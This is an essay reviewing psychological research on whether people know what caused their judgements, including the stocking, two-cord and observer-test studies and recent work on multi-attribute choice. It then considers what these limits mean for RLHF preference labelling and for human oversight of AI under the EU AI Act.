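# Human introspection and its limits: what people know about their own judgement, and what follows for overseeing AI

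## What does it mean to say that conscious reasoning does not direct behaviour?

Introspection is a way of forming beliefs about one's own mind that outside observers cannot use. The first experimental psychologists, in the late nineteenth century, treated it as their main method of observation. *Introspection* (Sackur, 2026) recounts that they had largely given it up by the 1920s, because their disputes kept coming down to one person's inner report against another's, with no public evidence to decide between them. The modern dispute is narrower and concerns whether people's explanations for their own choices describe what produced those choices. The answer now also matters outside psychology, because companies train AI models on people's judgements and lawmakers count on people to supervise AI systems.

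Suppose a woman looking for a flat to rent finds fifteen, rules out nine because they cost too much or are too far from her work, visits the other six, and is torn between two. After she rents one of them, a friend asks why she chose it. "The kitchen gets the morning light," she says. But suppose she saw this flat on a freezing afternoon, the agent had turned the heating up, and she would have taken the other one if the rooms had been cold. Suppose too that she first thought of the light in the kitchen when her friend asked.

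It is tempting to conclude that her conscious reasoning did not direct her behaviour. But that could mean any of four things:

- Ignorance: people do not know what caused a judgement.
- Invention: people make up reasons afterwards and sincerely offer them as the causes.
- Unnoticed influence: stimuli that people do not notice, or whose effect they do not notice, change what they decide.
- Inertness: conscious thought has no causal part in action.

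Ignorance, invention and unnoticed influence are all true of the woman in the story, but inertness is not, because her conscious reasoning affected what she did. She ruled out nine flats by doing sums about rent and travel, and she would have visited different flats if the sums had come out differently. On Thursday night she decided to ring the agent at nine the next morning, and she rang at nine because of that decision. The heating decided between flats that were nearly tied, at the end of a search that her conscious thinking had shaped from the start.

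A defender of inertness has a reply. Perhaps the brain activity underneath the sums did all the work, and the conscious experience of doing them merely went along with it. That may be so, but it needs an argument of its own, and nothing about the heating supplies one. The reply would apply just as well to a woman who knew exactly why she had picked her flat. Imagine that conscious thought is like the dial on a boiler, which the machinery moves and which moves nothing itself. If the dial were accurate she could read the causes of her choice straight off it, and inertness would be true while ignorance was false. (Telling a friend about the dial is itself an action, so a believer in inertness still has to explain how her words come to match a reading that had no part in producing them.)

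Psychologists can be pessimistic about introspection and still allow that consciousness may influence behaviour. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, hold that people cannot access a large part of their mental functioning, however hard they look inward. They attribute this to the way the mind is built, whereas Freud attributed it to a motive for keeping things hidden. Yet they also suggest, in passing, that the conscious impression of how steep a hill is may help people plan their effort.

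Ignorance, invention and unnoticed influence can also occur separately. The woman might have told her friend "No idea, I just liked it", which is ignorance without invention. Or she might have invented a reason on the spot and been right by luck. Ignorance can also be partial, since she might know that the rent influenced her but not that the heating did. And "unnoticed" covers two different situations. She felt the warmth of the rooms but didn't notice its effect on her, whereas a smell of bread might have been too faint for her to notice at all. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) distinguished these situations in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, perhaps the most famous paper in this debate. Later summaries of the paper tend to be less careful. Sackur, for example, reports in a single sentence that people lack access to the processes behind their judgements and that they produce plausible but inaccurate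 explanations, although an experiment could confirm either claim and refute the other.

### What evidence would bear on each claim

To test whether people know what caused their behaviour, an experimenter has to identify the cause without relying on what they say. The usual way is to vary one thing at random. For example, an experimenter could heat a flat for half of its visitors, chosen at random, leave it cold for the rest, and compare how many in each group take it. The experimenter would then ask the visitors whether the temperature affected their decision. The comparison gives the average effect of temperature across the group, so it cannot establish on its own why any one visitor decided as they did.

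Accurate answers would not prove that the visitors had looked inward, either. If a stranger who never saw the flat can guess equally well what swayed them, the visitors may have been guessing too. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test, in which a report counts as evidence of awareness only when it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has a general description of the situation. The test is good at detecting introspection but poor at ruling it out, because a visitor who does no better than the stranger may still have looked inward and found the same influences that the stranger guessed.

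A reason counts as invented only if it could not have been the cause, such as a balcony that the woman learnt about only after signing. A false report is not enough, because she may have known the real cause at the time and forgotten it since. Confabulation is sincerely giving a false or ungrounded account of one's reasons. Post-hoc rationalisation is constructing reasons for a judgement or act afterwards, and these reasons can happen to be true.

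Evidence for unnoticed influence must show both that the decision shifts with the stimulus and that people did not notice. The shift may vanish when another laboratory repeats the work, and one vague question at the end of a session can easily miss what a visitor noticed. Even when both findings hold up, the size of the effect matters. If heating changes the decision of only one visitor in five hundred, the claim is true but of little interest.

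To test whether conscious reasoning directs behaviour, researchers can change what people consciously think and see whether their actions change. For example, they can ask some flat-hunters to decide in advance when and where they will ring the agent, make no such request of others, and compare how many calls each group makes. They can also measure whether the brain has already begun an action before the person is conscious of intending it. People's mistakes about the causes of their past choices, however numerous, are not evidence either way.

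### Process, product and privileged access

Much of the argument depends on a distinction between process and product. The process is the set of operations that produces a judgement, feeling or thought, and the product is the result. For example, when people are asked for their mother's maiden name, the name (the product) comes to them at once, but they usually can't say how they retrieved it (the process).

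Nisbett and Wilson, who take this example from the psychologist George Miller, describe an acquaintance who insisted that he had observed the process. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which happened to be his mother's maiden name. But the uncle's surname is another product, and how it came to mind is as obscure as before. Similarly, the woman with the flat may remember picturing herself at breakfast in that kitchen. No doubt she did, but remembering the picture doesn't show whether it moved her to sign or merely passed through her mind while the warmth of the room persuaded her.

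The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) sets three minimum conditions for a process to count as introspection: it must produce beliefs about the mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is happening in it now or was happening a moment ago. By that standard, much of what people say about their choices is not introspection. When the woman explains herself a month later, she is remembering, and reasoning about what she remembers.

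She may also be inferring her reasons from her choice. To borrow the encyclopedia's example, people can learn that they like Thai food by noticing that they drive across town to get it, and a friend in the car could learn the same thing. The psychologist Daryl Bem built a general account on this idea. According to the encyclopedia article *Self-Perception Theory*, it holds that people work out their own attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, and that when their inner cues are weak they are no better placed to do this than an onlooker. So the woman might infer, without noticing, that she cares about light since she took the flat with the bright kitchen, and to her that could feel just like looking inward.

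Philosophers use the term privileged access for people's supposed advantage over onlookers, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as being in a better position than anyone else to acquire knowledge of one's own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* distinguishes the idea that self-knowledge is especially secure from the idea that people get it by a method available only to them. Either could be true without the other. The philosopher Crispin Wright makes a comparison with a kaleidoscope, which only one person can look into at a time. That person is the obvious one to ask about the colours, but may be colour-blind. A practical test of privileged access is whether someone knows something about her own mind that an observer with the same outward evidence would not.

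For products, the answer is very often yes. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and that they know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. This knowledge can even help them identify causes. A man who knows he hates being slapped on the back by strangers can explain his bad mood at a party when nobody else can, and the woman knows she was looking for somewhere to put a piano, which the agent may not know. But such knowledge can also mislead her. The breakfast scene is so vivid to her that she could mistake it for the cause, an error nobody else could make because only she can see it.

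One response is that causes were never a proper object of introspection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of this response, if people learn what they currently think and feel through a different and more trustworthy process, then perhaps only that process should be called introspection, and errors about causes are errors of some other kind. In that case, no number of mistakes about why the woman likes the flat could show that she is mistaken about liking it. Sackur writes that it remains to be seen whether self-knowledge in the social psychologist's sense is continuous with introspection of elementary mental processes.

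A wrong report of causes also doesn't make the judgement itself wrong. If the flat is dry, affordable and close to work, the woman chose well, whatever moved her and whatever she told her friend. Nor does a correct report make the judgement right. A man may correctly say that he signed because the agent flattered him, and the flat may still be damp. But a wrong report does weaken one reason for trusting the judgement. A friend who was about to rent next door because of the morning light should look at the kitchen first.

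### Training AI models and supervising AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training an AI model towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it as a method for goals that are hard to specify, because people often cannot put their preferences into words. In outline it works like this:

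1. A language model that can already follow instructions writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater, meaning a person whose job is to judge the model's outputs, picks the better answer. The record of that choice is a preference label.
3. Developers use a large number of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that raters choose.
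4. Developers then train the first model further. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Lambert gives two answers that a rater could easily be asked to compare, both written for a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins with sympathy, then suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across. Suppose a rater picks the sympathetic answer and, if asked, calls it more useful.

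In the basic procedure, the label records which answer the rater chose, and the rater's reasons are not used. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters add notes or mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but in the early work at the AI company Anthropic that Lambert describes, the strength of the preference was reduced to a binary choice before it reached the reward model.

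Unnoticed influence is therefore the claim that matters most to RLHF. If the sympathetic tone swayed a rater who believed she was judging usefulness, her label reflects that influence, and the reward model learns from it. Lambert warns that such biases, for example favouring an answer because of how it begins, can easily pass into the finished model. Ignorance makes the bias harder to correct, since developers cannot simply ask raters what swayed them and subtract its effect. Invention does little harm while only the rater's choice counts, but it would do more in variants of RLHF that learn from written feedback. Inertness hardly matters, because the label is the same whether or not conscious thought helped to produce it.

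This could explain at most some of an AI model's behaviour, because RLHF is now one part of a longer course of training that also includes practice on problems with checkable answers. AI models also supply some of the preference labels, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system and can correct, override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, which include critical uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Under the official text of the rule, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard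 or reverse that output, and halt the system. The requirement has not yet taken effect. An annotated copy of *Article 14* gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the others.

Here ignorance matters at least as much as unnoticed influence. A recruiter, for example, might use software that ranks the applicants for a post. She reads the top-ranked application first and finds it strong, but the ranking may have influenced her judgement. The law requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A training course can teach her that people in general lean on rankings, but not how to detect that she has just done so herself. If ignorance is true of cases like hers, she could pass the course, keep the warning in mind all day, and still be unable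 to say which of her verdicts the ranking had influenced.

Invention matters more to oversight than to RLHF, because supervisors often have to justify their decisions. Suppose the recruiter writes a paragraph on why she agreed with the software, and an auditor later reads it as proof that she checked the ranking independently. But the paragraph might read exactly the same if the ranking had decided her answer and she came up with the reasons afterwards. Inertness would also matter, because a warning that the recruiter consciously keeps in mind is useful only if keeping it in mind changes what she does.

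Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. This safeguard can work even if neither person has any insight into her own mind, provided that the same unnoticed influence does not affect both. The machine's answer might influence both of them if they see it before they look at the face.

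## Do people know what caused their judgements?

By the mid-1970s several psychologists had written that people cannot observe their own thinking, only its results. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that none of these psychologists cited any evidence about judgement or choice. The psychologists had extrapolated from perception and memory, where people cannot say how they see depth or recall a name. Their view also didn't explain why people answer readily when asked why they took a job or like a friend, or why those answers are sometimes right. Nisbett and Wilson wrote their 1977 paper to supply the missing evidence and explain both facts.

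"Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes three kinds of unawareness. People may not know that a stimulus was present, may not know that they responded to it, or may know about both without knowing that one caused the other.

In one listening experiment, people were unaware of a stimulus that affected their judgement. Volunteers followed a voice in one ear while sequences of tones played in the other. They reported hearing nothing in that ear. Later they couldn't tell the old sequences from new ones, but they liked the old ones better.

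Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment with a boa constrictor as evidence that people can be unaware of their own responses. People with a fear of snakes heard a recording that they took for their own heartbeat. It sped up whenever the word "shock" appeared on a screen, just before a real electric shock, and stayed steady during pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa than people who knew that the sound was not their heart. The experimenters thought the first group had concluded that snakes didn't frighten them so much. But when asked directly how frightened they were of snakes, people in that group gave no sign of having concluded this.

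Attribution theory explains people's behaviour in these experiments by the conclusions they draw about the causes of their own feelings. But people may not have drawn such conclusions, and their reports kept failing to support the theory. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, suspected that Nisbett and Wilson's argument served to protect the theory, because if people cannot report their mental processes, those failures don't count as evidence against it. Nisbett and Wilson had a good answer, which was that something the experimenter did had changed people's behaviour, whatever the mental process, and people didn't mention it when asked to explain themselves. This answer relies on people missing the link between a stimulus and a response, rather than on the response being hidden. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments are about people missing that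 link.

### Stockings, cords and an unpleasant teacher

In the most famous of these experiments, 52 passers-by took part in what they thought was a consumer survey. An interviewer showed them four pairs of nylon stockings in a row, asked which was the best quality, and then asked why. The four pairs were identical. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected them, virtually all of them denied it, usually with a worried look, as though they had misheard or the interviewer was mad. (Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying without success to manipulate the smell of the clothes. They also found it in a larger study, in which 378 people compared four different nightgowns.)

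They were not sure why shoppers chose the stockings on the right so often. They guessed that shoppers habitually look around first, and so hold off on whatever they see early. If so, the interviewer's question about position was slightly different from a question about the actual cause, which would be the order in which a shopper looked at the stockings. Someone who sincerely denied that position mattered might have agreed that she chose the last pair she examined.

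The psychologist Norman Maier had run a neater experiment in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution, which people found difficult, was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. He then asked how they had thought of it. One person said, "It just dawned on me," without suggesting a cause, while a psychology professor credited a vision of monkeys swinging from trees.

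After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them mentioned the moving cord. But Maier had also given some people another hint before the real one, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be useless. Everyone in that group credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part. So the people who correctly named the moving cord may have been picking the most plausible hint they had seen, which was also the only one.

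People can also mistake an effect of their judgement for its cause. Nisbett and Wilson filmed a teacher with a European accent who behaved warmly in one interview and coldly in another. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while a majority of those who saw the cold version found them irritating, so his manner had evidently affected how they judged these traits. Yet the students who saw the cold version insisted that the traits had made them dislike him.

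People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. In one study, 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's dirty crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description thought it had added to the impact.

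These studies cannot establish how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson openly admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (In fairness, they add that they were no better at predicting the effects themselves, and that most of the things they expected to influence people did nothing.)

### Explaining oneself with shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people don't observe the causes of their judgements but work out what would plausibly cause them, using theories they mostly share with those around them. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping when the light is changing. Others are common knowledge, such as the idea that flowers please people, or come from experience, as when a golfer knows that a bad round makes him grumpy. When all of these fail, people look for a cause that resembles the effect.

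Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people. They suspect that he asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his six worst enemies hadn't been there. Likewise, people may cite a stocking's weave rather than its place on a table because the weave is a more sensible reason for preferring it.

This theory also predicts when people will be right. They should be right when the real cause was easy to notice, is something people expect to have that effect, and has few plausible rivals. A man who has just been hit by a stranger can say why he dislikes the stranger. People should do badly when the cause is something like position or order, is the absence of an event, or seems too small for its effect. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked an overheated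 room.

Experience doesn't correct such theories very well. An insomniac who sleeps soundly in the most stressful week of his life can decide that the stress must have exhausted him.

### The observer test

Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that outsiders who share a participant's culture should explain her judgement about as well as she does. The test of this works as follows:

1. The experimenter varies several possible influences on a judgement and measures the average effect of each.
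2. Participants, having made the judgement, report how much each influence affected them.
3. Observers, who have read only a brief description of each influence, say how much it would affect them.
4. The experimenter compares the reports with the observers' predictions, and compares both with the measured effects.

If the observers give the same answers as the participants, the participants could have given theirs without introspection.

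Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows published such a test in 1977. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The files varied in whether they said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had been in a serious car accident, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Some readers also expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then reported how each of the five factors had affected each judgement. Observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how it would affect their liking for someone if she were quite physically attractive.

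The table gives the correlations that Nisbett and Wilson report, where 1 means perfect agreement in pattern and 0 means none.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose predictions correlated 0.98 with the measured effects. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On the other three judgements the readers were very inaccurate, and the observers were wrong in much the same way.

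The shared errors are better evidence of a common source than the shared success, because readers and observers could each reach a correct answer independently but are less likely to make the same mistake independently. That source could be a shared theory, but it might also be the question itself. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence does not hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, the cues from which people gather what an experimenter expects of them. Readers and observers might both have given the answer that seemed to be wanted. The same worry applies to the stockings, where Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

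Smith and Miller criticised the statistics. Nisbett and Bellows had averaged over all the readers before comparing reports with effects, so each correlation rests on five pairs of averages, one for each factor. Five points are too few to distinguish a correlation of −0.31 from a moderate positive one. Averaging can also hide self-knowledge. Suppose every reader exaggerated how much the spilt coffee had put her off, but the women it put off most also reported the largest effects. The average report would be wrong, although each woman would know something about how she differed from the others.

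Smith and Miller therefore obtained the original data and compared each reader's reports with her own ratings. They found small but statistically significant correlations, according to *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983), a master's thesis that reviews the dispute. Women who reported that an item had influenced them tended to have given above-average ratings for that item. This undermines the claim that the readers' accuracy was zero. It is weaker evidence that they looked inward, since a woman who remembers giving the applicant a high rating can infer that the applicant's good points must have impressed her. An observer who saw the rating could infer the same, but the original observers could not, because they had not seen it.

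Researchers still use the observer test, and Adam Morris and colleagues have used it in recent work on how people choose.

### Could the theory have failed?

Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their theory in a way that no result could refute. In the stocking study, Nisbett and Wilson explained the shoppers' failure to mention position by saying that position isn't a plausible cause. But if every shopper had said "I suppose I just took the one on the right", Nisbett and Wilson could have replied that position is plausible after all and that the shoppers had guessed correctly. The distinction between process and product creates a similar problem if every accurate report counts as knowledge of a product and every inaccurate one as ignorance of a process, because then no report could show that someone knows a process.

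The observer test answers much of this objection, because the observers' answers provide an independent measure of what is plausible. If the women who read the files had been clearly more accurate than the observers, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. But Nisbett and Wilson report no observers' predictions for the stockings, so the objection still holds there. MacCoun concludes that the flaw is not fatal if researchers define their terms strictly in advance.

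Smith and Miller also raised a problem that is harder to fix. They argued that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that participants could not detect. In most of these experiments, a cause is a difference between groups that received different treatments, and each person receives only one treatment. A shopper saw the stockings once, in one order. To know that position had influenced her, she would have to know what she would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order. The researchers could detect the effect only by pooling the choices of 52 people.

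Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that "life itself has a between design". People meet a warm teacher or a cold one, never the same teacher both ways. They are right about daily life, and the point matters to anyone who relies on people's explanations. But the reply also weakens the original thesis. If a single choice provides too little evidence for anyone to work out its cause, the shopper may have been mistaken because she lacked evidence, rather than because a mental process was hidden from her.

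MacCoun describes several studies that gave people more evidence by having them make many judgements in which the influences varied. Peter White asked people to rate 32 fictitious individuals, and found that those who explained each rating immediately were more accurate, on three of five traits, than those who waited a week. When he averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, the advantage disappeared. In a study by Wright and Rip, high-school students and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges, and each person described their own priorities better than the rest of the family could. But in a study by Weiss and Brown, women who had recorded their moods daily for two months misjudged what those moods had depended on, and observers misjudged it in almost exactly the same way.

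The results are less contradictory than they look, because the women had to think back over two months. But Nisbett and Ross also objected to repeated judgements. A student who has just ranked 32 colleges may notice that she put the nearby ones at the top, but anyone who read her list could notice the same thing.

### One shopper and fifty-two

Even a perfectly reliable group result doesn't show what happened in a particular case. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have chosen each pair of stockings. So some of the people who chose the rightmost pair might well have chosen it wherever it lay on the table. One of them may have chosen it because she felt a slight difference in the fabric, real or imagined, in which case she would have been right to deny that position had swayed her.

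But the shoppers cannot all have been right. Virtually all of them denied the effect, and if every denial had been true, the experiment would have found almost no effect. It shows that some shoppers were mistaken, but not which ones.

In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment on word association, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. So about half of the students who gave the expected answer after memorising the pair would have given it anyway, and a student who explained that his mother used Tide may have been right. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students thought the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports did not match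 the real influence well. For some pairs nobody reported an effect, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

Whether a group experiment is enough depends on what the evidence is for. A company training a reward model on many preference labels mainly needs to know how much a response's position sways raters on average, which a group experiment can measure. But an auditor reading one recruiter's explanation needs to know what swayed her, and a group average doesn't show that.

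An experimenter can examine an individual's explanation of her choice more directly by secretly giving her the option she rejected and asking why she chose it. This method is used to study choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) took up choice blindness after noting that no research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, although Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies.

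### Was it introspection that failed?

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that introspection should reveal the decision process itself, and that sceptics who cite the stocking study wrongly expect it to reveal what caused that process. On this view, a shopper might notice by introspecting that she compared the pairs, hesitated, and came to feel that one was finer. The position of the stockings would have triggered or influenced that process without being a step in it.

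This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't show that the shopper's explanation was right. The interviewer asked why she had chosen that pair, and if the reason was its position, her answer was wrong, even if she could have truthfully described hesitating. Nisbett and Wilson would also say that the comparing and hesitating she experienced were intermediate products, like the professor's monkeys, and not the process itself. But if everything a person can notice counts as a product, it is unclear what noticing a process would involve. Smith and Miller had complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report.

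*Telling Just What We Know* also argues that the sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and retrospection. The interviewer questioned the shopper after she had announced her choice, so she may have answered by remembering or by working out a likely reason. Nisbett and Wilson partly concede this, accepting that their studies don't prove that people could never report such processes accurately. To prove that, they write, an experimenter would have to do things like interrupt people mid-judgement or tell them beforehand to watch their own thinking. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, whose work on thinking aloud appeared in 1980, likewise attribute much of the failure to asking people afterwards.

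MacCoun tested some of these remedies. He had students rate 32 fictitious people while thinking aloud, while paying careful attention to how they reached each rating, or with no special instructions. Some explained their ratings immediately and others a week later. Observers who saw the ratings also tried to explain them. The explanations were more accurate than chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. With only 146 people across nine conditions, he could easily have missed a modest benefit.

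## How accurately can people report the way they choose?

Thinking aloud did little for MacCoun's students, but there are good theoretical reasons to expect it to help. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report only what they have attended to. A person holds a few items in short-term memory at a time, perhaps four, and can put them into words directly. Most of them are gone moments later. Some pass into long-term memory, but she then has to retrieve them, and may retrieve something similar instead.

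For example, someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can report the 7, the 3 she carried and the 315 she reached on the way, because each was briefly in her mind. When she adds 3 to 4, the answer comes to mind at once, so she has no steps to report.

Thinking aloud means saying whatever is in mind during a task, without explaining it. If a person's thoughts are already in words, saying them should not change how she does the task, and if they are pictures, finding the words should only slow her down. But if she must give a reason for every step, she has to look for information she would otherwise have ignored, and this can change what she does.

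The experiments that Ericsson and Simon review mostly bear this out. In one, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished the correct letter in each pair. They solved about as many problems as 20 people who worked in silence, but took roughly 50 per cent longer. In another, people had to give a reason for each move in a puzzle with discs and pegs, and they found shorter solutions than people who gave no reasons. (Giving reasons improved their performance here, though it can also make a judgement worse.)

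Some mental processes happen outside attention, so people cannot report them. For example, people recognise a face without noticing which features they used. Practice can also move a task that once took thought outside attention, so a novice may be able to describe steps that an expert cannot. In a 1935 study, people solved a long run of anagrams, all scrambled in the same simple pattern, and never mentioned the pattern. When the experimenters used a more complicated pattern, people did notice it.

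This theory is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's than it sounds. Ericsson and Simon point out that their theory says people can report exactly what Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know, such as their sensations, plans and the intermediate results of their thinking. The two pairs disagree mainly about what the famous failures prove.

### Why "why?" is a hard question

When an interviewer asks people afterwards why they did something, the relevant thoughts may already have faded from memory. The question may not even prompt them to search their memories. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson cite, the experimenter told people that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" That wording seems to invite people to guess rather than recall.

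Other questions are about information that was never in memory, such as which pair a shopper in the stocking study would have chosen if the pairs had been in a different order.

Ericsson and Simon also point out a neglected detail of Maier's two-cord experiment. The people who did not remember the hint were those who said the solution had come to them in a single step. Everyone who described more than one step mentioned the moving cord. This fits the theory, but it may be partly true by definition, since anyone who mentions the cord has described an extra step.

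Better evidence comes from tasks in which people state a rule as they go. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, sorting cards by a rule is the kind of task in which people keep the rule in mind.

Ericsson and Simon's theory is open to the complaint that Smith and Miller had made about Nisbett and Wilson's, that no result could refute it unless researchers can establish what a person attended to without relying on her report. Ericsson and Simon concede that Nisbett and Wilson's studies provide little evidence about what people attended to, and that they themselves can only speculate about it until someone runs studies designed to find out.

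Even thinking aloud may leave out too much. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy* (Hurlburt, 1990) describes training people to report what they were experiencing at the moment they heard a beep. Some took half an hour to describe one second of experience. People often reported having experienced words and pictures at the same time, which nobody could have described aloud as they happened. But Hurlburt deliberately does not ask people why they had an experience, so his method does not address what caused a choice.

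### Comparing reports with a hundred choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) compared people's reports of how they had chosen with 100 choices each person had made. In two studies, people chose between imaginary rental homes. In a third, they chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer for one of their picks. Each choice presented two options in a table of nine attributes, which for the homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic.

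Afterwards, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute and how they had combined the attributes to decide. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices and compared the results with that person's report. Each study had between 235 and 251 people after the researchers excluded those who were careless or had misunderstood.

People's choices can reveal how much weight they give each attribute. In a simplified example, a woman choosing between two flats gives size a weight of 0.8, light 0.5 and quiet 0.2. Flat A scores 0.9 for size, 0.2 for light and 0.5 for quiet, while flat B scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 0.92 for A and 0.82 for B, so she will probably choose A. If she counted all three attributes equally, B would score higher, at 1.7 to 1.6. One choice proves little, but after 100 choices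 a computer can estimate which weights and which method best fit her choices.

The weight correlation measures how well the pattern of weights someone reports matches the pattern fitted to her choices. The table shows three reports this woman might give.

| | Size | Light | Quiet | Correlation with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to her choices | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| She understates every weight equally | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1 |
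| She overrates light and underrates size | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| She reverses the order | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1 |

She gets a perfect correlation in the first report, despite understating everything, because the differences between her weights are right.

In the real studies, with nine attributes, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. The results for homes were far better than specialists expected. When Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists forecast 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average forecast of 0.32.

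People were worse at naming their method. The models included three ways of weighting attributes (by degree, equally, or using only one attribute) and two ways of comparing options (by how much better one home was on an attribute, or just by which was better). That makes six methods, so a person who guessed would be fully right one time in six. In the two homes studies, 35 and 36 per cent of people were fully right, and in the film study 47 per cent were. On this question, the decision scientists' forecast of 36 per cent for homes was almost exactly correct.

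So most people seemed to get at least part of their method wrong. But the researchers could only estimate which method each person had actually used. When they tested their analysis on simulated choosers whose methods they already knew, it identified the method correctly for more than 80 per cent of them. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the analysis rather than in people's reports.

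The different ways people choose may also help explain why earlier studies of repeated choices found less self-knowledge. Those studies assumed that everyone weighed all the attributes by degree, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of their participants did. Someone who chose by size alone, and said so, could have looked inaccurate because the researchers were fitting the wrong model.

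### Did they look inward?

People might have worked out their weights by looking back over their choices, as anyone else could. To test this, Morris and colleagues had each of 421 observers go through every choice that one earlier participant had made. The observers saw each pair of options, clicked on the one the participant had chosen, and then answered the same questions about how she had chosen. Unlike the original participants, they earned a bonus for accuracy. This was a much stricter comparison than Nisbett and Bellows's, whose observers had read only brief descriptions.

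The participants' average correlation was still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Participants were also more likely to name the correct method, though the evidence for this was weaker. The observers' scores for homes are high enough to suggest that a person could reach much of the participants' accuracy without introspection.

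The participants' advantage also might not come from introspection. Someone who lives in Manhattan might infer from that fact that she is unusually willing to accept a small home, while an observer who doesn't know where she lives could not. Morris and colleagues tested for this kind of reasoning. If people had relied on theories about people like themselves, observers from similar backgrounds should have guessed more accurately, but they didn't. People with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate either. These results make the explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because a person can know things about herself that someone of the same age, race and gender wouldn't guess.

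Another possibility is that many people decided how to choose and then remembered the decision. For example, a woman might decide, after comparing three pairs of homes, to always pick the one with the better kitchen. An observer would have to infer that rule from her choices, but she could remember making it. She would have privileged access, but only to her plan, and even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have that kind of access.

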